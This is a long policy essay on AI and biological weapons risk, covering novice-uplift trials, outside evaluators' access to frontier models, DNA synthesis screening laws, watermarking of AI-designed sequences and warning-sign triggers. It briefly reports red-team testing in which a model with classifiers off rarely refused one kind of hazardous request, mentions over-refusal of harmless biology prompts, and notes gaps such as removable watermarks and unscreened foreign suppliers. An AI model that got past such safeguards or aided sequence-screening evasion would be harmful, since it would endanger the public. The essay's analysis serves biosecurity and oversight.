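If chatbots in mid-2025 often misled novices, as the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests, then Brent and McKelvey were probably too confident about how much older models could help novices. But bad advice is easier to fix than missing tacit knowledge, so the trial's result is also less reassuring than it seemed to people who attributed it to a lack of practical skill.

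The results for novices without AI are further evidence that tacit knowledge is not an absolute barrier. About one in fifteen completed the core tasks within eight weeks, using search engines and videos but no teacher. Hong and colleagues also report that, even without AI, people did much better than expected on one task that planners had thought would be hard because it depended on tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which suggests that some practical skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. However, about fourteen in fifteen of the novices without AI did not complete the core tasks, although the organisers had provided everything they needed.

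Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 RAND report on safeguards, takes a position between the two. Guerra said that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast, "but luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. This is hard to reconcile with Brent and McKelvey's conclusion, which RAND had published eight months earlier, or with Gates's claim that the capability exists today, although "most" leaves open that some thresholds may have been crossed. Owens also reported that Guerra's team was studying how AI agents might lower the expertise needed.

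Two weeks later, Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, called for layers of defence before these capabilities become "undeniably advanced". That is a good argument against waiting for Panjabi's "proof" that AI has reduced the need for laboratory experience. Governments would need time to expand the screening that Panjabi pairs with this sign. Anthropic has also found that better models may be available by the time a laboratory trial finishes.

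### Who tests the models now

To detect whether AI is replacing expert judgment, Panjabi wants independent evaluators to red-team models before companies deploy them. Evaluators already do much of this testing, but at the companies' invitation.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are the main government testers. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had worked with both, under their earlier names, and with several private assessors. It gave the outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch. OpenAI said it reported their findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant", which gave it considerable control over what the public learned.

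Specialist evaluators produce more of the detailed public work on biology. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. OpenAI supplied versions with the safeguards planned for release, and one with no biological safeguards so that SecureBio could measure the model's underlying ability. OpenAI also suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio published a summary on 2 December, with a link to the full report.

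SecureBio found that, with OpenAI's separate classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused one kind of hazardous request. In response, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the public was probably not in immediate danger, but the update added a second layer of protection. Another developer, xAI, uses the outside firm LatchBio to test its models' biological abilities before and after release.

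Evaluators' freedom to publish has varied a lot. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much better terms for METR. Six METR staff received equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, much as employees do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

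OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

None of these four is mainly a biosecurity organisation, though METR has some relevant experience because one of its researchers was a senior author of the novice trial. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. So the people who know most about biological risk don't have the most access to the companies. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

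| Evaluator | Access | Publication | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US government institutes | Early and near-final models, by agreement | Companies report some findings themselves | None of their own |
| SecureBio, for GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days from first access to final report, including a version without safeguards | Its own report, after launch | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Its own reports, with narrow redactions | None announced |
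| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Within an agreed scope | Their own reports; OpenAI may redact or request delays | None announced |

### Why testing before release is not enough

Evaluators can try to persuade a company to fix a problem, and can embarrass it if it doesn't. SecureBio complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that access varies between developers, that companies often decide what the tests cover, and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as ones that confirm or add evidence to claims about safety. As with the accord's audits, a scope like this may leave out the main dangers.

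Only governments can compel a delay. The European Commission now has that power, and the US Commerce Department, which houses the American institute, showed in June that it could use export controls to similar effect. According to SecureBio, officials had raised their worries about the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model in informal conversations, and the department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model. The fears were about hacking, where experts can observe dangerous abilities fairly directly. SecureBio expects such improvisation to be more dangerous in biology, where it is harder to tell when a model has become dangerous.

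SecureBio wants the government to require independent biological tests of any model it buys or deploys. It also wants some protection from lawsuits for developers that submit to testing and address the risks that testers find. SecureBio stands to gain work from such a rule, but using government contracts is sensible because Congress would not have to license every model. The legal protection needs more care, because if it covers a developer whenever a model passes, the developer will prefer easy tests. Virginia has ordered a study of a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check AI systems and award a seal of approval.

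Time would be short even if testing were compulsory. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the federal framework set up in June gives the government at most 30 days before a release. The novice trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, plus months for recruitment and analysis, so only written tests and red-teaming can be done before a release.

Models also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular checks on how models respond to 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most results were stable between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. This looks like a welcome correction of overcaution, but the model's handling of hazardous prompts could have changed just as quietly, long after the evaluators had finished their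 report.

A workable version of Panjabi's proposal would therefore need quick tests before release and laboratory trials that continue afterwards. The trials could start with each new generation of models and follow a design everyone had agreed in advance, including how much uplift would count as serious. If the trials found serious uplift, a regulator would need the power to restrict a model already on sale. Such restrictions would work for a model offered through a company's own service, but not for one whose weights anyone can download, so developers of open models would have to wait for at least some of the laboratory results before release.

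## Tracing AI-designed sequences and screening DNA orders

Panjabi's second warning sign is an order for an AI-generated sequence of concern, or the use of one in an automated laboratory. A DNA company might notice a suspicious order the day it arrives, while a laboratory trial takes months to show whether AI is making people more capable.

A DNA company's software can often detect that a sequence resembles something dangerous. But the company has no reliable way of knowing whether AI was involved unless the customer says so or some record travels with the sequence. The order is a string of letters, which looks the same whether a scientist copied it from a database, changed it by hand or got it from an AI model. An automated laboratory has the same problem.

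Vaccine researchers sometimes have good reasons to order sequences of concern, and many now use AI in their design work, so the event may already have happened. The sign would be more useful if it counted only orders from customers with no legitimate purpose. A company should refuse such an order and alert the authorities, whether or not AI designed the sequence. The origin matters afterwards, when investigators want to know which tool produced the design and whether anyone else is using it in the same way.

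### What the Commission recommended

In response to this sign, Panjabi proposes watermarking and tracing, which he credits to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. The Commission's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) is a short document that adds AI to its list of technologies the United States should develop against biological threats. It calls for investment in "watermarking, fingerprinting, and provenance tools for biological design systems". A watermark is a hidden mark that a design tool deliberately adds to its output. Fingerprinting usually means identifying a tool by traces it leaves unintentionally, and provenance tools record where a design came from.

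The Commission also wants forensic tools that can distinguish natural sequences from AI-generated ones. These might help when nobody has marked the design.

The Commission is asking here for research money, and doesn't specify who would have to use the tools or what a DNA company should do when it finds a mark. Panjabi goes further, writing that his warning sign "requires" the tools. His other two actions, testing models before deployment and screening more widely at DNA suppliers and laboratories, are also on the Commission's list, although he credits it only with the watermarks. His own contribution was to attach a warning sign to each of the three actions.

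### Google DeepMind's watermark

Google DeepMind announced the most developed tool of this kind nine days before Panjabi's article came out. *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a family of watermarking methods for synthetic biology, meant to strengthen biosecurity and scientific integrity.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a designer can often choose between several amino acids at a given position without much effect on how the protein works. An algorithm can steer those choices to form a watermark, a pattern that only someone with the right key can detect. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes how a DNA company could use a key to check that an incoming order contains the watermark and that the watermark matches what the customer said about the design.

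Watermarking a protein might stop it from working. DeepMind tested this on binders, which are proteins designed to attach to a particular target, by making watermarked and ordinary versions for three targets. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* that, for all three, the watermarked designs succeeded as often as the ordinary ones, attached as strongly and were just as diverse. In early work with academic partners, DeepMind also watermarked the genome of an AI-designed virus that infects bacteria, and the virus still functioned.

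These results are good evidence that a protein can carry a watermark and remain useful, at least if it is a binder. They are weaker evidence of how well the watermark can be detected. DeepMind called detection near-perfect, but its announcement gave no rate and listed resistance to deliberate tampering as an unsolved problem. In Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation*, outside experts warned that the AI technologies that add the watermarks can also remove them.

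Researchers outside DeepMind are also working on this. A year earlier, *Securing the Language of Life* (2025) proposed two watermarks for AI-designed DNA, one of which carries over into the encoded protein. Both are meant to withstand deliberate attacks as well as natural mutations. The claim that they can will deserve more confidence once outsiders have tried hard to break them and failed.

DeepMind also built a watermark into a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the shapes of proteins, so everyone who runs that version gets a marked structure. This is a good safeguard against users who would switch the watermark off. But a DNA company receives a sequence and usually has no structure to check, so the mark is probably more useful to managers of scientific databases, who want to label artificial entries correctly.

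### What a missing watermark means

SynthID Bio would not detect Panjabi's warning sign directly. DeepMind and NTI both treat its watermark as reassurance. A mark from a design tool with good safeguards suggests that a sequence is probably safe, so the DNA company can spend less time on an unfamiliar order. Someone planning harm would presumably use a tool that adds no mark, so the company would learn something about them only from the mark's absence.

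How much it learned would depend on how many harmless customers used watermarked tools. Suppose, with invented figures, that DNA companies receive 10,000 orders for unfamiliar sequences, of which ten are dangerous, and that none of those ten carries a watermark.

| Share of harmless orders with a watermark | Orders without one | Chance that an order without one is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
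| 40% | About 6,000 | 1 in 600 |
| 95% | About 510 | 1 in 51 |
| 99% | About 110 | 1 in 11 |

A missing watermark is hardly suspicious when adoption is at 40%. At 99% it is worth a phone call, though ten in eleven of the people called will still be innocent. Most of the security benefit comes only when adoption is nearly universal. Companies would benefit earlier, because even at 40% they could clear thousands of orders faster.

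Developers are unlikely to adopt watermarking that widely by choice, and no US law requires them to. NTI reports that most users can access powerful biological AI models without encountering any guardrails. The Commission acknowledges that no company can oversee open-source models, and watermarking offers no protection if a user can remove it from the software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the White House's newest screening policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of design tools.

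DNA companies would also have to check for the marks. If every developer invented its own watermark, a company might need dozens of keys and would have to decide which developers deserved its trust. A common standard would help. NTI is developing one with the firm Lattice Automation for the information that accompanies a biological design. James Diggans, who runs policy and biosecurity at the DNA maker Twist Bioscience and commented on DeepMind's paper before publication, called watermarking "a promising new addition to the biosecurity toolbox". (His company is one of those that would have to do the checking, so his support counts for something.)

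Watermarks could make things worse if a trusted tool's safeguards failed, because a dangerous design would then carry a mark suggesting it was safe. A DNA company should therefore use the watermark to shorten its checks on an order, but never to skip them. DeepMind describes the watermark as one layer of protection, alongside safeguards in the model and checks on customers.

### How screening works

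Synthesis screening doesn't depend on knowing whether AI was involved. When a laboratory orders DNA, software compares the sequence with databases of known threats. Most orders match nothing worrying and go ahead. If the software flags one, an employee has to work out whether the sequence is dangerous, since harmless sequences can resemble dangerous ones.

The company also checks that the customer and their institution are real, and that they have a plausible use for what they ordered. If doubts remain, it can ask questions, refuse the order or report it. It keeps a record so that investigators can trace the sequence if something goes wrong later.

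Each check makes up for weaknesses in the others. Screening software can miss some sequences that AI has altered. The customer check still works when a sequence is unfamiliar, because it examines the person placing the order. It will probably matter more as AI designs become less similar to the sequences in the databases. Like Anthropic's vetting of users, the customer check is weakest against a genuine scientist with a worrying sponsor.

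When DNA is made on a benchtop synthesizer, no supplier's employee sees the sequence. Federal health guidance therefore recommends that manufacturers of these machines identify sequences of concern before synthesis and verify that their customers are legitimate, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. The guidance also recommends that everyone involved record transfers of sequences of concern.

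*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what the funder Sentinel Bio thinks a good system would look like by 2030. More than 80% of companies that provide DNA or benchtop devices would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get genetic material cheaply and with little trouble. If the 90% applies only to the companies that screen, about 28% of all companies would still miss a dangerous order (90% of 80% is 72%). That is why Monrad and colleagues also want rules and disclosures to leave a bad actor unsure which providers are lax.

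Panjabi wants everyone to agree on the conditions in advance, but a government that published exactly which orders would set off an alarm would help people avoid detection. It could instead publish the action it would take, the deadline and the agency responsible, and keep the details of detection confidential.

### From voluntary practice to a condition of funding

Screening DNA orders started as a voluntary practice among private companies. After scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus in 2002, they began looking for ways to prevent misuse, and by the middle of that decade they had developed screening software for DNA companies. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium,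 wrote a common protocol for checking orders and customers.

The White House first tied federal money to screening on 29 April 2024, under President Biden's executive order on AI. The White House science office (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) to encourage DNA companies to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable screening mechanisms". Researchers who took federal life sciences funding would have to buy DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that followed the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Suppliers had to attest that they screened sequences and customers, reported suspicious orders to the FBI and retained records, according to a forum summary, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. Attestation is better than no check at all, but it relies on the company's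 own account of what it does.

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 on biological research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took eighteen months. The order called for much the same thing as the Biden framework and kept the words "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable", so the delay had little to do with principle. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, quoted the order's language in supporting it.

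The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed going further. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* quotes the plan's warning that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". The plan would require institutions that receive federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders, and would replace voluntary attestation with enforcement. It would also create a way for DNA companies to share information about suspicious customers.

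The replacement came on 5 November 2026, four weeks after Panjabi's article. The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening requires everyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop equipment only from certified suppliers, which must verify customers and sequences. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, must write the standards and the tests. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, until October 2027, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a story in the journal *Science*.

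Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told Science that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but he worried that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time with no assurance of funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some of its key terms vague and expected it to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

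The policy answers part of Panjabi's complaint about voluntary safeguards, and officials adopted it without waiting for any of his warning signs. But it relies on conditions attached to federal funding, so a company or private individual who takes no federal life sciences money can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will find it simpler to screen every customer once they have to screen some. Many probably will screen everyone, since running two systems costs money, but a supplier that mainly serves private buyers has less reason to.

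A separate July 2026 policy on high-risk research also focuses on the point where a design becomes physical. It covers plans to create or modify certain dangerous agents that began as computer designs, but mostly does not cover purely computational work.

### The Senate bill

The bill that Panjabi said had not moved since January is almost certainly S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it on 29 January with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In his office's announcement, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), Cotton argued that American innovations should neither reach bad actors nor be "hamstrung by outdated federal policies".

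The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding regulations. The main duties are these:

- Suppliers would have to screen orders against an official list of sequences of concern, and verify the identity and legitimacy of their customers.
- The department would keep the list up to date, with a fast procedure for adding sequences provisionally.
- Auditors would check compliance, partly by sending test orders at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period, after which it could lose its certified status.
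- Anyone receiving federal funds could buy only from suppliers that complied.

These duties apply to anyone who makes synthetic DNA and sells it to people in the United States, and to anyone who makes, distributes or resells synthesis equipment for people there. The equipment expressly includes benchtop synthesizers.

The bill does not mention cloud laboratories. A cloud laboratory that made DNA and sold it to its users would presumably count as a supplier, but one that bought DNA and ran experiments on it for a remote client would be an ordinary customer. The supplier would check the laboratory, but the bill would not require the laboratory to check the client. Half of Panjabi's second warning sign concerns sequences run through an automated laboratory, and even if Congress passed the bill as written, the government might have no way to learn that someone had done this.

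The bill also doesn't explicitly require suppliers to keep records. The regulations might well do so, since auditors could hardly confirm that a supplier had screened its orders without seeing some records. But tracing depends on how long companies keep records and who may see them, and Congress would be leaving both to the department. The bill also doesn't mention AI or address where a sequence came from. The closest it comes is directing NIST to develop guidelines for deciding whether a new sequence is a sequence of concern, and to do research on models that predict what a sequence does. That could be more useful than a watermark, because it would help with dangerous designs from tools that don't add one.

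The attorney general could sue anyone who broke the screening rules. A court could order them to stop and impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual or $750,000 on an organisation, and these limits would rise with inflation. (The provision refers to a grace period in a paragraph that doesn't exist, so the text will need correcting.) A large supplier could afford $750,000, but losing its certified status would probably hurt more, because every laboratory with federal funding would have to buy from other suppliers.

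| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose purchases it covers | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | All buyers in the United States |
| How anyone knows a supplier screens | The supplier attests to it | Certification, with tests from NIST | Audits and random test orders |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Covered | Covered, but only new machines | Covered when sold |
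| Consequence of breaking the rules | Loss of funded customers | Loss of funded customers | The same, plus damages of up to $750,000 |
| Status in early December 2026 | Replaced | Being phased in | Not passed |

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. In April, the tracker on AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* still listed no other action, and Panjabi's remark suggests that nothing had changed by October. In November, NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urged Congress to close the gap for buyers without federal funding, using text that "has already been written". If the bill hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Cotton and Klobuchar would have to introduce it again.

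Lack of support doesn't seem to explain the delay. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, which asked Congress to act in its current session. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed as well, according to FAI (2026), a think tank that helped to organise the letter. Their support is more telling because their companies would have to follow the rule, while the AI companies would not. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, objected to the Commerce Department's powers in Warner's AI bill. S. 3741 would also give that department new powers, but Cruz doesn't seem to have explained publicly why the bill has been delayed.

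The November policy may have made the bill look less urgent, but a later president can withdraw it as easily as this president replaced the previous policy. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the AI policy advocacy group ARI, warned that "policy whiplash" between administrations could discourage companies from investing in screening. The eighteen months without a settled rule support this warning.

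### Cost

Screening requires a supplier to buy software, employ people who can interpret a match and sometimes delay orders, mostly from harmless customers. The burden would fall hardest on small suppliers and lesser-known laboratories.

Supporters reply that much of the industry already bears these costs. In welcoming the bill, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) noted that many leading American firms already follow its standards. This reply is less convincing for the remaining firms, which may have avoided screening because of the expense. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks, meaning that the industry could shape the rules to suit itself. Large suppliers that already screen would have little reason to oppose a standard that their smaller rivals struggled to meet.

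But the present arrangement is unfair to suppliers that screen voluntarily, since they pay for screening and lose the occasional customer to suppliers that don't. A universal rule would remove the advantage of not screening. The bill also tries to limit the burden by letting suppliers offer faster reviews to universities and other institutions with a good record, and skip the customer check for clearly harmless products. The Commerce Department would provide technical help with ambiguous orders, which should matter most to small firms without a specialist.

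### Foreign suppliers

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the November policy applies only within the United States. A determined buyer could therefore order DNA from abroad.

S. 3741 would deal with part of this by requiring sellers anywhere in the world to screen orders from customers in the United States. Hopkins expects this kind of requirement to spread screening worldwide without a treaty, because few suppliers would want to give up the American market. Other product standards have spread this way, and it is probably quicker than negotiation.

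An American rule would not reach a foreign supplier with no American customers. The American government could also struggle to collect damages from a company with no assets in the country. The scientists in Anthropic's cases worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so many of them probably buy their DNA from suppliers that no American rule would cover. A state programme may be able to make its own DNA. Like the other physical barriers, screening mainly stops individuals and small groups.

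Gronvall raised two further objections that foreign cooperation would not resolve. The policy covers only new benchtop machines and only encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones or offer trade-ins, so existing machines stay in use. Screening synthetic DNA also doesn't stop people from obtaining dangerous material in other ways. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines, hospitals and other preparations that would help in any pandemic. A government can do both, and screening costs little compared with stockpiling vaccines, so a modest reduction in risk would justify it.

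### Plans in Europe and Britain

The European Union may end up with broader rules than the United States. According to ARI (2026), the European Commission included screening in biotechnology legislation that it regards as a priority. This is the Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. The proposal would apply to companies that sell in the EU regardless of who funds the customer's research, and in this respect it is closer to S. 3741 than to the November policy. The European Parliament and the member governments had to agree to it before it could become binding.

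The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024 that asked suppliers and researchers to check orders and customers. Hopkins lists both efforts, along with one in New Zealand, as parallel to the American one, and recommends that the United States align its requirements with international ISO standards. This would be worth doing early, because if American and European regulators kept different lists of sequences of concern, a supplier with customers on both sides of the Atlantic would have to screen each order against both lists, and an order flagged in one place might be missed in the other.

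## Whether agreed triggers are the right approach

Governments could require DNA screening, model testing and watermarks without any trigger. Panjabi wants people to tie such measures to signs they have agreed on in advance, and no one seems to have published a direct reply to him by early December 2026. The objections have to come from work on the wider problem. His argument needs five premises, which he doesn't set out as a list:

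1. The moment to decide comes before people agree that there is a crisis.
2. People can name the early signs in advance and recognise them when they appear.
3. Someone is in a position to see each sign and has a duty to report it.
4. Whoever is responsible will take the agreed action.
5. Physical barriers will hold long enough for the action to help.

For a trigger to work, people have to recognise the sign, report it, act on it and do so in time. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding (an invented figure), all four would succeed only about 41% of the time.

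### Whether the decisive moment comes early

Panjabi writes that in almost every crisis he worked on, "the decisive moment arrived before anyone agreed there was one". The late Ebola declaration of 2014 fits this, and so does COVID-19. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, COVID-19 exposed public health systems that governments had built to document and react to cases rather than give early warning.

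But Panjabi is generalising from crises. After a disaster, anyone can find an early moment when action would have helped, and easily forget similar moments that weren't followed by one. The harm from delay is also more obvious in an outbreak that doubles every few days than in a gradual rise in what AI can do.

The current disagreement among experts better supports the premise. Gates says that AI can already help small groups design a weapon that could kill hundreds of millions. Guerra, RAND's lead author on safeguards, wrote in September that AI models were "not yet advanced enough to design human-infecting viruses". MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that quite a few scientists consider current measures sufficient. Panjabi sides with Gates, and complains that nothing happened when AI crossed the line. If Guerra is right, there was no response because AI had not yet reached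 that point. The experts never agreed on a test for whether it had, so Panjabi has a good case for setting the condition early, even if he is wrong about what has already happened.

### Whether people would recognise the signs

One of Panjabi's three signs, an order for a DNA sequence, is a definite event with a date and a customer. The other two depend on contested words. One is that someone "without advanced biological expertise" overcomes problems that needed "expert judgment", and the other is proof that AI has "substantially" reduced the experience needed.

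Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the same evidence meets Panjabi's sign. In July, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cited controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had a leading AI model. An official who wanted to act could say that non-experts were now doing expert work. One who preferred to wait could reply that the trials tested written plans rather than laboratory work, and that the only large laboratory trial found no significant benefit.

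Better measurement would help, but it is difficult. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises an expert roundtable held in June 2025, weak evaluations and poor data make it hard to set credible baselines. SecureBio publishes an index that combines a model's results on several biological tests into one score. Scores have clearly risen over successive generations, but some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers have added safeguards that make them refuse risky tasks. If a regulator tied a trigger to this score, a model could become more capable while its safeguards lowered its score. The regulator would then have no warning if someone found a way around those safeguards.

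Negotiators could replace the contested words with numbers. For example, they might agree that the sign has appeared when novices with AI finish a fixed set of harmless laboratory tasks at twice the rate of novices without it. Any such number would be partly arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but people could at least tell whether it had been exceeded.

Agreed triggers would also need a rule for unclear results, which will be common. Panjabi asks for "proof" that AI has reduced the need for experience, so an inconclusive trial would lead to no new precautions. The opposite rule would require precautions whenever evaluators could no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic applied that rule to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Because that rule produces more false alarms, it is better suited to precautions that aren't very burdensome.

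### Whether anyone can see the signs and must report them

Companies together have most of the information needed to spot a warning sign, but each has only part of it. AI developers see what people ask their models, DNA suppliers what people order, and laboratories what people do there. To know that a novice has used AI to solve an expert's problem, for example, someone would have to know the person's training, read the conversation and find out whether the experiment worked.

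Reporting requirements are also patchy. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but according to a Belfer Center paper, the United States has no federal system for reporting AI incidents or stopping a deployment. Companies also have limited commercial reasons to look hard for such incidents. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues contrast this with cybersecurity, where firms spend money on defence because they are often the victims. The harm from a biological attack would fall mostly on the public and governments, even if a company's practices had contributed to it.

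In Issues in Science and Technology, Edward You, a former FBI agent who helped write the first federal guidance on DNA screening, describes a further gap. The guidance, published in 2010, had to address what people were ordering and with what intent. The experts drew up lists and screens for the orders but did much less about intent. He says he would now also invite people who understand logistics and the relationships between customers and vendors. This seems sensible, since someone who has spent years selling to laboratories may notice an odd customer whom a biologist would miss.

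RAND analysts argue for pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, which could reveal patterns that would look like noise to any one of them, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026).

The gain from pooling flags could be large. In the earlier invented example, a classifier screens 100,000 biologists, ten of whom mean harm. It catches nine of the ten but also flags about 1,000 innocent people. Suppose a DNA supplier's checks on the same biologists are equally accurate and the two systems make their mistakes independently. About ten innocent people and eight dangerous ones would then appear on both lists, and investigators could talk to all eighteen in a week. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a vaccine researcher who works on dangerous viruses will tend to be flagged by both systems.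 Pooling would also require companies to share information about customers who have mostly done nothing wrong, so Congress would have to decide who may see it and for how long.

### Whether anyone would act

A public promise makes inaction more embarrassing, and the AI companies did switch on stronger safeguards in 2025 when they thought they might have reached their thresholds. But the people who make a promise may change their minds or leave office. Anthropic later revised its commitments, and the Trump administration replaced its predecessor's screening framework. Panjabi doesn't say who would be bound by his triggers, which makes them even easier to abandon.

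Exercises give some idea of how officials would cope. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten that RAND ran with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally released an AI-generated virus, causing a global pandemic, while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The exercises revealed difficult decisions, missing capabilities and institutional problems. Officials in a real crisis would probably find it harder, because the participants knew that bad decisions would have no political, financial or personal consequences.

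One remedy is to leave officials less to decide. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund with "automatic emergency funding triggers", which would release money for surveillance and testing without a new vote. They also propose a reserve of biotechnology companies that would lend laboratories, computing power and factories to the government in an emergency. Their model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines agree in advance to carry troops and supplies when the military needs them. Such agreements apply Panjabi's idea to the response, and they avoid one of its difficulties because a signed contract stays in force when officials change.

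Automatic action is risky when the condition that triggers it is unreliable, as most AI warning signs would be at first. Releasing money for more testing is safe to automate because a mistake costs little and officials can stop spending, but withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on is not safe to automate.

### Whether the physical barriers leave enough time

In August 2026, researchers reported in *Science* that they had used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Guerra treats the result as a warning, but points out that it took elite scientists with state-of-the-art equipment and the resources to test hundreds of designs. Axios also described the amount of manual laboratory work as a barrier to making a weapon, although a former official told the outlet that AI gives people with limited experience a greater chance of success.

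Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call practical know-how "a significant remaining barrier, but a shrinking one". They expect laboratory automation and AI troubleshooting to reduce it further. They draw some lessons from efforts to control nuclear weapons, but stress that biology has no clear equivalent to enriched uranium or plutonium. A nuclear weapon requires one of these materials, and producing either is expensive and leaves traces that other governments can detect. As Guerra notes, some people can obtain biological material without buying synthetic DNA, so they can get round Panjabi's physical checkpoints.

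The timing is more worrying than the barriers themselves. According to ScholarPeer, the hardest of RAND's measures would take more than four years to build. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete has doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. An earlier, longer-term analysis estimated seven months. Over four years, the length would grow about 115-fold at the slower rate and more than 2,000-fold at the faster one. These estimates mostly concern software and hacking, and laboratory work will surely move more slowly. But a government that waited for the barrier to weaken before starting a four-year project would be relying on it to weaken very slowly.

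This objection applies only to measures that take a long time, such as building a network of laboratories that detects new viruses, which has to start before any warning sign appears. A regulator could require an AI company to restrict a model within days, so it can wait for a sign before doing that.

### Detecting danger and responding to it

A more basic problem is that the actions Panjabi proposes are needed to detect the signs that would trigger them. Independent testing would reveal that AI was helping non-experts, tracing would show that AI had designed a sequence, and screening would show that someone had ordered it. Governments that waited for these signs before introducing the measures would probably never see the signs.

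Panjabi partly recognises this. He writes that the first two signs "require" testing and tracing, which suggests that he wants those tools in place beforehand, and he wants screening expanded now. On this reading, his proposals are sensible, but they prepare for a trigger. Screening does a little more, since a supplier can refuse a dangerous order it detects.

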